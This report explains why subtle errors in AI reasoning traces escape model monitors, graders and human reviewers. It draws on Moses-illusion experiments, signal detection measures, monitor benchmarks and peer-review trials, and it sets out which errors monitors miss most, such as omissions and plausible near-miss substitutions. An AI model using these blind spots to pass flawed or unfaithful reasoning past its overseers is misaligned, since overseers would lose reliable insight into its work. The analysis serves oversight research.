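# Why subtle errors in reasoning traces escape both models and human overseers

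## What counts as a subtle error, and how catching one is measured

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that an AI language model writes before or alongside its answer. Models write this text mainly because working in steps improves their answers, but people and other models can also read it to look for mistakes or signs of misconduct. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in such monitoring as a safety measure, while acknowledging that it misses some misbehaviour.

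Both people and models catch glaring errors far more often than plausible ones. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments on people, studies of professional checkers, and tests in which models grade, monitor or re-read reasoning. Comparing such different studies requires some agreement on what counts as a subtle error and what counts as catching one.

### One calculation in four versions

A shop sells notebooks at £4 each. An order of ten or more gets 25% off the notebooks, and delivery costs £5. How much do 12 notebooks cost, including delivery?

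| Version | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | (1) 12 notebooks at £4 cost £48. (2) The order is for ten or more, so the 25% discount applies. (3) 25% of £48 is £12, which leaves £36. (4) Delivery adds £5. | £41 |
| Blatant error | (1) 12 notebooks at £4 cost £48. (2) The order is for ten or more, so the 25% discount applies. (3) 25% of £48 is £12, which leaves £3,600. (4) Delivery adds £5. | £3,605 |
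| Plausible substitution | (1) 12 notebooks at £4 cost £48. (2) The order is for ten or more, so the 20% discount applies. (3) 20% of £48 is £9.60, which leaves £38.40. (4) Delivery adds £5. | £43.40 |
| Step removed | (1) 12 notebooks at £4 cost £48. (2) 25% of £48 is £12, which leaves £36. (3) Delivery adds £5. | £41 |

A reader can see that £3,600 is a strange price for a dozen notebooks without knowing the problem. The 20% discount is harder to catch because all the arithmetic that follows from it is right, and a reader will notice the slip only by comparing the figure with the one in the problem. In the last version every sentence is true, so a reader will notice the error only by thinking to ask whether the order is large enough for the discount.

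Salience is how strongly an error stands out from its context to a reader who is not looking for that error. A subtle error is one with low salience. It can still be serious, as when the 20% slip leads to overcharging the customer, and a conspicuous error such as a misspelt word can be harmless. Researchers have to establish salience separately from detection, because if "subtle" simply meant "often missed", the claim that readers miss subtle errors would be true by definition.

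Errors also differ in kind. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how far users trust flawed explanations, uses three categories. An omission leaves out a premise or inference that the conclusion needs, though the chain still seems plausible. A contradiction makes the chain inconsistent, such as by applying the discount in step 2 and then treating the order as too small for one in step 3. A fabrication ("hallucination" in the study) introduces something with no basis in the problem, such as a loyalty card worth another £2. Errors of the same kind can be easy or hard to notice. A contradiction is obvious between neighbouring lines but may be nearly invisible when spread over three hundred lines.

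A right-answer flaw is a reasoning error in a trace whose final answer is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 to get the correct perimeter. A flawed trace can also reach the right answer by luck. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about which parameter of a violin model shifts when a mute is placed on the bridge, and in which direction. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The correct parameter was a frequency, which also falls, because the mute adds mass.

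Such flaws occur without anyone planting them. Among the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 24 combined a correct answer with a reasoning error, though the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of those. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 66 of 996 mathematical solutions with correct answers scored 3 or less on a process rubric that gives up to 7 points for covering the steps of a standard solution. That 6.6% only loosely indicates how often such flaws occur, since an unusual but valid solution could also score badly.

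The fourth notebook trace skips a step but asserts nothing false, so whether it contains an error depends on the rubric. The grading prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) counts skipped steps as reasoning flaws, even when the final answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues count only false assertions, so they accept an omitted derivation unless something false follows from it. Rubrics also differ on mistakes that the model later corrects. Yeadon and colleagues still mark the earliest false statement, whereas the instructions in *OPV* (2025) treat a step as correct if a later revision fixes it. Two studies can therefore report different detection rates for the same checker on the same traces.

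### Who does the checking

A checker is anyone or anything that reads a trace to find errors. Checkers come in three main kinds, and they do different jobs.

A monitor is a model that reads another model's trace and flags problems. The model being monitored is usually an agent, which carries out long tasks with tools and some autonomy. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, so that an action can be blocked before it does harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists ordinary mistakes, as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, among the problems monitors look for.

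Human graders, and increasingly models, score or rank a model's outputs. Developers often use these scores to train the model to produce more of whatever scored well, which rewards any flaw the grader overlooked. *PRIME* (2026) therefore argues for grading the derivation as well as the final answer, because a grader that checks only the answer accepts solutions that reached it by coincidence. In research, expert human graders' labels are also usually the standard for judging everyone else's performance.

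In a self-check, a model inspects its own trace for errors or for changes someone else has made. Models do this unprompted, ordinarily to improve the answer. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found moderate amounts of verification in traces that reached correct answers, including some that started out wrong and recovered only near the final step. A dependable self-check would be useful for oversight because it needs no second reader.

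### Correct reasoning and faithful reasoning

The argument in a reasoning trace may be wrong, or the trace may misdescribe how the model reached its answer. These two failures are easy to confuse. Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects the computation behind the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written trace, and unfaithful when a shortcut from prompt to answer bypasses the trace.

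Barez and colleagues recount a case where a model's explanation was correct arithmetic but did not faithfully describe how it got the answer. Asked for 36 + 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku relied partly on something like a lookup table, with internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. An explanation can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model wrongly takes the discount to be 20%, calculates with that figure and writes it down.

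Measurements also suggest that the two properties are largely separate. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithfulness and wrong final answers across the datasets and models it covered. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), 58% of the mismatches between text and computation were steps written after the model had already settled on an answer, and many of these still looked like normal reasoning. A reader who accepts such a step has not necessarily missed an error. Some studies make the two properties harder to separate. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), for example, treats a skipped step as a sign of unfaithfulness, but a skipped step is also a gap in the argument.

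Whether a trace contains a subtle error is a question of correctness, which a reader can in principle settle from the problem and the trace alone. Judging faithfulness requires evidence about the model's internals or experiments on its behaviour. However, a reader can find only the errors that appear in the trace, and models now need to write down less of their work. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without written working, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6 minutes.

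### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate is the share of flawed traces that a checker flags. A high hit rate alone doesn't show that a checker can tell flawed traces from sound ones, because a checker that flags every trace scores 100%. In tests by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest hit rate of the eight monitors, 97.2%, but it flagged 94.5% of all the traces it read and passed only 7.8% of the sound ones.

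Any test therefore also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound traces that the checker flags. Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate with the share of sound traces that the checker passes. A checker that flags every trace scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a more informative combination. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) both apply it to language models. The theory assumes that each trace gives the checker some amount of evidence that an error is present. Sound traces tend to give little and flawed traces more, but the two bell curves overlap, and the checker flags whatever exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their spread:

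d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], gives the position of the threshold. A positive c means the checker leans toward not flagging.

A checker with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Instructions to be more suspicious might raise its hit rate to 95% and its false-alarm rate to 32%. The hit rate looks much better, but d′ is still about 2.1 because only the threshold has moved. If the original checker catches only 30% of subtle errors, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, its d′ for those errors is about 0.8. The subtle errors lie closer to sound text on the evidence scale, and changing the threshold won't separate them better.

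| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, in Yeadon and colleagues | 97.2% | 92.2% | 52.5% | about 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, in Yeadon and colleagues | 72.6% | 3.9% | 84.4% | about 2.4 |
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 85% | about 2.1 |

The zero in the first row requires a small correction to the formula, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the total number of cases when calculating each rate. With 100 flawed and 100 sound traces, both rates become 100.5/101, so d′ is zero.

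d′ is unreliable when hit or false-alarm rates are near 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's d′ of 0.5 suggests a slight ability to tell flawed traces from sound ones, but when Yeadon and colleagues ranked traces by the monitor's stated confidence, the monitor did slightly worse than chance. The simple formula also assumes that the two curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* describes a version for unequal widths, as well as measures based on confidence ratings, which give more information than a yes or no.

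A monitor can flag a flawed trace for a reason unrelated to its flaw, so none of these figures shows that the monitor found the actual error. Localisation is a stricter test, which requires the monitor to name the step where the first error occurs. Yeadon and colleagues count a success only when the monitor flags the trace and names exactly the right step. In their pilot, six human annotators read 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step was allowed. A low localisation score therefore partly reflects uncertainty about where an error begins.

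### When errors are rare

When flawed traces are rare, a checker with a good hit rate and a modest false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the checker with 80% hits and 10% false alarms reads 10,000 traces, of which 1% are flawed. It flags 80 of the 100 flawed traces and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about 7.5% of its 1,070 alarms are true.

Catching more errors would barely help, since even with a perfect hit rate only about 9% of alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise that to about 45%. The problem can be hard to see on test sets, because they usually contain a much higher share of errors than ordinary use does. If half the traces were flawed, 89% of the original checker's alarms would be correct.

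In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a model acting as judge raised 15 flags in solutions whose final answers were correct, and a domain expert confirmed 7 as errors. People who investigate flags like these may reasonably start to doubt them, and subtle errors are the easiest real errors to dismiss on a quick second look.

### Planted errors and natural errors

One of the two ways researchers obtain flawed traces is to plant an error themselves, usually in a trace they believe to be sound. They know where the error is and what kind it is, and they can show readers the same trace with and without it, or with a glaring and a plausible version of the same mistake. This makes planted errors better for testing whether an error's salience affects whether readers miss it. But editing a trace can introduce a second, unintended error. This happened in 3.3% of the chains in *Critical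 or Compliant?*, which generated sound chains, screened them with another model and then edited in omissions, contradictions and fabrications.

Planted errors cannot establish how often models make such mistakes, or how well a checker would catch real ones. Yeadon and colleagues point out that an inserted flaw need not resemble the errors models make. An edit may clash with the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find, or it may be a kind of error that models seldom make.

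Natural errors are mistakes that a model or an author made unprompted and that experts later found. These are the errors checkers face in practice, but they vary in length, subject and difficulty as well as in how noticeable they are, so it is hard to say why a reader missed any particular one. Their labels are also less certain. Yeadon and colleagues combined physicists' annotations with a debate between models, but the lead author still had to decide the final label for 16 of the 24 right-answer flaws.

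Natural data sets are also most likely to leave out subtle errors, because they include an error only if an expert noticed it. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers were available during labelling, which could have made subtle errors in traces with correct answers easier to miss. A trace with a missed error is labelled sound, so a monitor is scored as raising a false alarm if it finds the error and as correct if it overlooks it. Hit rates on natural errors therefore probably overstate how often monitors catch subtle ones, by an amount that cannot be determined from the data set alone.

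## Laboratory experiments on distorted sentences

Psychologists have been planting errors in single sentences since the early 1980s. They can control how noticeable the error is and ask afterwards whether the reader already knew the right word.

### Moses and the Ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that the man in the biblical story is Noah. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, the Moses illusion, in 1981. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), participants answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as though nothing were wrong, even though they had the relevant knowledge and knew that some questions might be unanswerable.

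In a second experiment, participants judged whether statements were true or false, so they no longer had to come up with an answer. The false name also now came first. The error rate fell to 26.5%, which Speckmann and Unkelbach attribute to the shift of focus towards the name. However, Erickson and Mattson concluded that focus was not the underlying cause of the illusion, according to Büttner's (2002) thesis *Moses and the Ark*, which tabulates two decades of such experiments. Focus does seem to play some part. In a French study that Büttner lists, participants missed 9.2% of false names after an opening such as "It was Moses who", and 34.1% when the opening put a different word in focus.

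The third experiment varied the false name, and the illusion disappeared when the question said that Nixon took the animals aboard. The Nixon question has the same grammar as the Moses question, is no more unanswerable, and takes no more knowledge of the Ark to reject. But Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament patriarch, while Nixon has no connection with the story. This comparison is the clearest evidence that an error is harder to notice when the false name is similar to the correct one.

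The effect also varies with how closely the false name is related to the right one. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, also in Büttner's table, participants missed 29% of closely related false names and 16% of more distantly related ones. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reports that ratings of the similarity between the two names predicted which errors readers caught. Those ratings measure how subtle an error is without relying on whether readers detect it.

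People are also more likely to miss an error when it fits the situation. Barton and Sanford (1993), whose results Büttner tabulates, asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. In one version, 80% of readers noticed the problem when the crash involved a bicycle, but only 26% did when it involved a plane. Burial is a natural topic after a plane crash, so the question seems to fit. In another version, adding details relevant to the choice of burial place cut detection from 76% to 49%.

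### When the right answer is on the screen

Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people to test whether earlier participants were only being polite or were not trying very hard. Each participant answered 40 trivia questions, half of them distorted, by choosing one of four options: the answer that would fit the undistorted question, a wrong answer, "can't say" and "don't know". The instructions explained that "can't say" was correct for any unanswerable question.

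In the first experiment, 98 students gave the Moses-type answer to an average of 9.74 of the 20 distorted questions, or 49%. On average, they chose "can't say" for 7.88 distorted questions and only 2.12 sound ones, which suggests that they understood the option.

The second experiment, with 200 people online, reworded the option as "This question can't be answered in this form". Half of the participants saw the options in shuffled order, to test whether people were just picking the first answer listed, but this made no reliable difference. Afterwards everyone answered an open question about each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. Excluding cases where a participant did not know the fact lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

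That check may even be too strict, because reading a distorted question can damage the knowledge it tests. Kamas and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants later gave the false name as the answer 13.8% of the time if they had seen it in a question, compared with 3.3% if the question had named nobody. Some people who failed the check may therefore have known the fact before reading the distorted question. An overlooked error can also mislead the reader later.

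The last two experiments added financial incentives. One group of students received no bonus, a second gained or lost 15 cents per answer, and a third 30 cents, for a maximum of €12. Answering "don't know" cost nothing. In experiment 3, Moses-type answers fell from 9.58 out of 20 without incentives to 8.05 with the higher ones. Experiment 4 repeated the test with 298 students and the clearer wording of the "can't be answered" option.

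| Stake per answer, experiment 4 | Distorted questions answered as if sound | Distorted questions called unanswerable | "Don't know" to distorted questions | Sound questions called unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.24 | 9.58 | 1.64 | 2.29 |
| 15 cents | 7.49 | 9.33 | 2.71 | 2.21 |
| 30 cents | 7.49 | 9.33 | 2.52 | 2.18 |

All figures are averages out of 20. The fall in Moses-type answers was not statistically significant in this experiment, though it was when Speckmann and Unkelbach pooled the two experiments. They estimate they paid about €4 for each Moses-type answer avoided.

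Despite that small improvement, participants with money at stake in experiment 4 were no better at detecting distortions, though they said "don't know" more often. If "can't be answered" counts as a flag, every group had a hit rate of 47% or 48% and a false-alarm rate of about 11%, which gives a d′ of about 1.15.

### Why readers miss the wrong name

One explanation is that readers notice that "Moses" is wrong, assume the questioner meant Noah and answer the intended question. Reder and Kusbit (1991), whose work Kamas and colleagues continued, tested this with two sets of instructions. Participants in the "gist" condition had to ignore any distortion and answer the intended question, while those in the "literal" condition had to respond "can't say" to distorted questions. If people first notice the error and then decide to overlook it, the literal task should be easier because it leaves out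 the second step. Participants were instead faster and more accurate in the gist condition. In one of the experiments, 76% of answers were correct with gist instructions and 57% with literal ones, according to Büttner's table.

Speckmann and Unkelbach point out that this test relies on people remembering and following the instructions. Their own experiments are more convincing on this point, because a cooperative participant who had noticed the error could have picked the correct option on the screen.

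Reder and Kusbit also ruled out two simpler explanations, that readers skip over the false name and that they fail to recall the relevant fact. Word-by-word reading times showed that readers spent, if anything, longer on the false name when they missed the error than when they caught it. Participants who had studied the facts beforehand answered faster and knew more of the answers, but they caught no more distortions.

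The remaining explanation was partial matching, in which a reader compares the question with a stored memory and accepts it once enough of it fits. The animals, the pairs and the Ark all fit the story of Noah. Moses adds to the fit because he is a biblical figure, an old man with a beard and a character in another story about water. Nixon adds nothing, so the match falls short. Kamas and colleagues argue that memory has to work this way because we rarely encounter anything in exactly the form we stored it. They cite S., a mnemonist with an extremely exact memory, who had trouble recognising faces because expressions kept changing.

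They then tried to help people catch distortions and analysed the results with signal detection theory. Their measure of sensitivity, A′, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

| Help given | Illusion rate, without → with | A′, without → with | Readiness to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the fact first, with "NOAH" in capitals | 29% → 24% | 0.888 → 0.896 (not reliable) | No reliable change |
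| Looking only for distortions, without answering | 37% → 38% | 0.792 → 0.827 (not reliable) | Higher |
| Printing the critical word in capitals | 36% → 23% | 0.791 → 0.831 | Higher |
| Answering a question about what sets the false name apart | 42% → 30% | 0.792 → 0.836 | No reliable change |

Even when capitals in the question marked exactly where to look, readers missed about a quarter of the distortions. They also wrongly rejected 9% of sound questions instead of 4%. For the last kind of help, participants answered another question before the Ark question, such as "What sea did Moses part?", which brought to mind a feature that Moses does not share with Noah. This raised sensitivity without making people reliably more suspicious. A preceding question about something the two men have in common did not help. Kamas and colleagues concluded that people match features of a word instead of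 the word as a whole, so drawing attention to the word strengthens the misleading features along with those that reveal the error.

Partial matching is one case of good-enough comprehension, the broader idea that readers often settle for an interpretation adequate for the task without working out the full meaning. The idea also covers sentences in which no single fact is wrong. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to say what it means, because it starts by comparing numbers of people and ends by comparing numbers of visits. In *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse*, Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard (2021) gave 276 people Greek sentences of this kind. Monolinguals rejected 39% of them and bilinguals 56%, although both groups judged over 80% of the ordinary comparison sentences correctly.

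Good-enough comprehension is often described as a race in which quick, shallow reading finishes before a slower, more careful analysis. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested whether readers need extra time to catch the error and whether those who miss it notice anything wrong. They asked people to answer first under time pressure and mental load, then again with unlimited time. Some people avoided the illusion even in their first answer. Those who fell for it were less confident than when they answered sound questions, so they had partly registered the mismatch without acting on it. A checker's confidence may therefore provide information that is not in its verdict.

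### Noisy-channel inference

Noisy-channel theories treat reading as an inference about what a writer meant, given that writers make slips and readers misperceive words. A reader weighs each possible meaning by Bayes' rule:

P(intended | read) ∝ P(intended) × P(read | intended)

The first term on the right is how likely the writer was to intend that meaning, before considering the words on the page. The second is how likely a writer who intended that meaning would be to produce those words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products have to be rescaled to add up to 100%.

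Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99.8% of people who ask about the Ark mean Noah, 0.1% mean Moses, perhaps as a trick, and 0.1% mean Nixon. Suppose also that someone who means Noah writes "Moses" by mistake once in a hundred times and "Nixon" once in a hundred thousand.

| Name read | Name intended | P(intended) | P(read given intended) | Product | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
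| Moses | Noah | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.00998 | 91% |
| Moses | Moses | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 9% |
| Nixon | Noah | 0.998 | 0.00001 | 0.00000998 | 1% |
| Nixon | Nixon | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 99% |

The reader corrects "Moses" to "Noah" but reads "Nixon" literally. Such corrections are useful in everyday reading because most of them recover what the writer meant. This account also fits the lowered confidence that Beucler and colleagues found, since a reader who is 91% sure still has some doubt.

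The theory has more trouble explaining results from the laboratory. Speckmann and Unkelbach distorted half of their questions and warned participants that some would be unanswerable. If a reader adjusted to this and considered Noah and Moses equally likely to be intended, the same slip rate would leave only a 1% chance that "Moses" meant "Noah". Such a reader would catch nearly every distortion, but real participants missed about half. The theory can be right only if readers bring their everyday expectations into the laboratory and adjust them too little. Bottoms and colleagues (2010) found some evidence of adjustment in *Memory and the Moses illusion*. People caught more errors when errors were more common, though they still missed many.

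Partial matching and noisy-channel inference both suggest that omissions should be hard to catch. A missing phrase contains nothing that conflicts with memory, and readers are used to repairing omissions because they are common slips. The Moses experiments cannot test this because they replaced words instead of removing them.

### Expertise and hard-to-read fonts

Expertise appears to offer some protection. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether people still overlook errors that contradict knowledge in their own field, and Speckmann and Unkelbach summarise the finding as showing that expertise reduces the illusion. Reder and Kusbit found that studying the facts did not help, perhaps because someone who has just read that Noah built the Ark has learned nothing new about Moses, whereas an expert knows many things that distinguish two similar terms.

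Another way to reduce the illusion is to make the question harder to read. In *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) printed questions in an easy or a difficult font. With the difficult font, people caught more distortions but gave fewer correct answers to a sound question. Song and Schwarz interpret this as people relying less on the first answer that came to mind. That helps when the first answer is wrong but hurts when it is right, so the result does not show that readers became better at telling distorted questions from sound ones.

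The wider claim that difficult fonts make people process text more deeply is contested. *Is less readable liked better?* (Gao, Dera and colleagues, 2019) cites findings for and against it. Its three experiments, with 513 readers of Dutch poetry, did not show the predicted benefit of a hard-to-read font for difficult poems, though they measured enjoyment and perceived clarity, not error detection. The font effect is too uncertain to justify making reasoning traces harder to read.

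### The same test on language models

Early tests on language models gave mixed results and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fell for 72% of semantic illusions, such as a question that placed Barcelona's Sagrada Família in Madrid. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three other types of illusion, using the probabilities the models assigned to words and sentences, and found no consistent human-like effect.

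More recent work with the same kind of measure did find one. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten fairly small models on short Dutch stories. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes no sense because she hasn't eaten one before. The models assigned "apple" a higher probability if the story had mentioned an apple that Megan did not eat. People also read such words more easily after a misleading mention. A wrong term or figure in a reasoning trace might likewise look more natural if it has already appeared in another role.

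A July 2026 study comes closer to a checker's task. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and falsified 4,618 of them. A program deleted one qualifying phrase from 2,678 definitions. In another 1,940, it replaced important words with related but incorrect ones, chosen to be neither synonyms nor obviously out of place. Six models, all since superseded, then judged whether each original and falsified definition was correct and explained why.

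| Model | Deletions caught | Substitutions caught | Correct definitions rejected | d′, deletions | d′, substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 48.4% | 83.2% | 25.4% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 93.9% | 99.0% | 66.8% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 94.4% | 98.7% | 83.7% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 91.6% | 98.3% | 62.2% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
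| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 89.6% | 95.5% | 77.8% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 87.2% | 96.0% | 67.1% | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The d′ values follow from the rates Ejaz and colleagues report. Their main finding was that the models rejected far too many correct definitions. Five of the six had high hit rates only because they rejected nearly every definition, including most of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest hit rate, but its d′ is similar to or better than that of several models that caught almost twice as many deletions.

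Every model caught fewer deletions than substitutions. Of the 69 falsified definitions that all six models accepted, 62 had a phrase missing. One defined "conversational" as describing an interactive system in which the interaction resembles a human dialogue, omitting that the interaction is between the user and the system.

This is weaker evidence about omissions than it first appears, for three reasons. The program tried a deletion first and made substitutions only where that failed, so the two sets contain different definitions. A substitution could also change several words, while a deletion always removed a single phrase. Finally, some shortened definitions are arguably still acceptable. In a sample of 50 falsified definitions that Opus accepted, the researchers judged that it had engaged with or noticed the problem in 62% and let it pass, which is more a failure to judge what counts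 as an error than a failure to notice one.

In other cases a model restored the missing phrase in its own words. The standard defines standby redundancy as keeping spare elements inactive until a failure occurs in a primary element. The falsified version left out "in a primary element", but GPT-5.2 with reasoning explained that the spare takes over when the primary element fails, and accepted the definition. Opus did the same with demand paging, which moves data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs it. The falsified version did not say where the data went, but Opus described pages being loaded "into main memory" and accepted the definition.

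This closely resembles the repair of "Moses" to "Noah", except that the model wrote the repair down. It had the missing information but used it to make sense of the definition, not to find the gap. A monitor or grader that summarises a trace before judging it could make the same mistake by correcting an error in its summary and then judging the summary.

Ejaz and colleagues found 78 falsified definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one non-reasoning model rejected. They suggest that reasoning and broad background knowledge can mask an omission. The count only weakly supports this, because the four non-reasoning models rejected most definitions, sound or not, so at least one would often have rejected a falsified definition by accident. In a direct comparison, GPT-5.2 with reasoning caught almost the same share of falsified definitions as it did without reasoning (96.1%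 against 96.2%) and wrongly rejected far fewer correct ones. The two examples show how reasoning can hide an omission, but they do not show that it usually does.

### Predictions for checkers of traces

The experiments mostly tested people reading one sentence at a time. Applying the results to models, or to traces hundreds of lines long, always involves some extrapolation, but some of the predictions below are much better supported than others.

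1. The closer a wrong step is to what the checker expects to read, the less often the checker will notice it. For human readers this follows directly from the comparison of Moses with Nixon and from the graded effects of similarity. Extending it to models is an extrapolation. It predicts that monitors and graders will miss more near-miss substitutions than glaring ones, even when both do equal damage to the argument.

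2. Knowing the right fact will not guarantee that a checker notices the wrong one. This follows directly from the knowledge check in Speckmann and Unkelbach's second experiment. For models, the restored definitions are suggestive examples. A checker that can solve a problem unaided should therefore still accept some flawed solutions to it. The further claim that a model will overlook changes to its own trace is an extrapolation, with a loose human parallel in choice blindness, where people fail to notice that someone has switched the option they chose.

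3. General encouragement to be careful will help little, and mostly by changing how readily a checker flags or abstains. The experiments with money and with capital letters support this directly for people. Instructions to a model to be vigilant should, by extrapolation, raise its false-alarm rate along with its hit rate. Asking about the feature that separates the right step from a plausible wrong one should do more for sensitivity, as the question about Moses and the sea did.

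4. Omissions will be the hardest errors to catch. This is an extrapolation, because the Moses experiments contained only substitutions. Partial matching and noisy-channel inference both point this way, and so does the study of software definitions, despite the flaws in its comparison. The prediction would fail if checkers caught missing steps as often as plausible substitutions in otherwise similar traces.

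5. An expected conclusion will protect the steps that lead to it. This is the most speculative extrapolation of the five. It draws on the plane-crash questions, in which readers noticed less when the context made the request seem natural, and it would make answer confirmation bias in graders a relative of the Moses illusion. One result counts against it: Kamas and colleagues found no reliable gain in sensitivity when participants stopped answering the questions and only looked for distortions. If the pull of a ready answer were the main cause of the illusion, removing the need to answer should have helped more.

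## Studies of professional checkers

Most participants in the sentence experiments were students or online volunteers, with little at stake and no training in finding errors. Journal reviewers, mathematicians, radiologists and teachers check things as part of their work, and other people rely on the results. If inexperience or indifference explained the missed errors, these professionals should do much better.

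### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight deliberate weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They received reports from 221 reviewers, 53% of those they had asked, and the average report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses. The researchers also hid the authors' identities from some reviewers and required some to sign their reports, but the group averages all fell between 1.7 and 2.1. Reviewers who sign have a reputation to protect, so this result suggests that making reviewers personally responsible does little to improve detection, much as money did little in the Moses experiments.

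These counts include only the errors that reviewers wrote down. Trisha Greenhalgh, who had unknowingly taken part in a *BMJ* test with eight planted errors, described her review in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had told the *BMJ* that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to look for more errors.

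Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training helps. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives which treatment. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, knowing that the papers belonged to a study. Everyone was sent the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package based on the same material, and a third had no training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

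| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more major error, which still left around six of the nine unreported. On the third paper, the trained groups' advantage was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their starting scores. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper deserved rejection, so the trial could not measure how often reviewers would wrongly reject a sound paper, and part of the gain may come from a greater readiness to criticise.

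Haste doesn't seem to explain why reviewers miss errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) reports that reviewers in one trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, with or without training. The meta-analysis pooled four training trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied considerably between trials.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a later analysis of the *BMJ* trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that in all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns its participants. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but under 40% of the others did. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors in general, so stopping early, as Greenhalgh did, cannot explain all of the low scores.

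Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. A plausible reason is that anyone trained to appraise randomised trials knows to check the randomisation, but to notice a problem of context, a reviewer must compare the paper with something outside it. The trial cannot confirm this explanation, because nobody rated how noticeable the errors were separately from how often reviewers found them.

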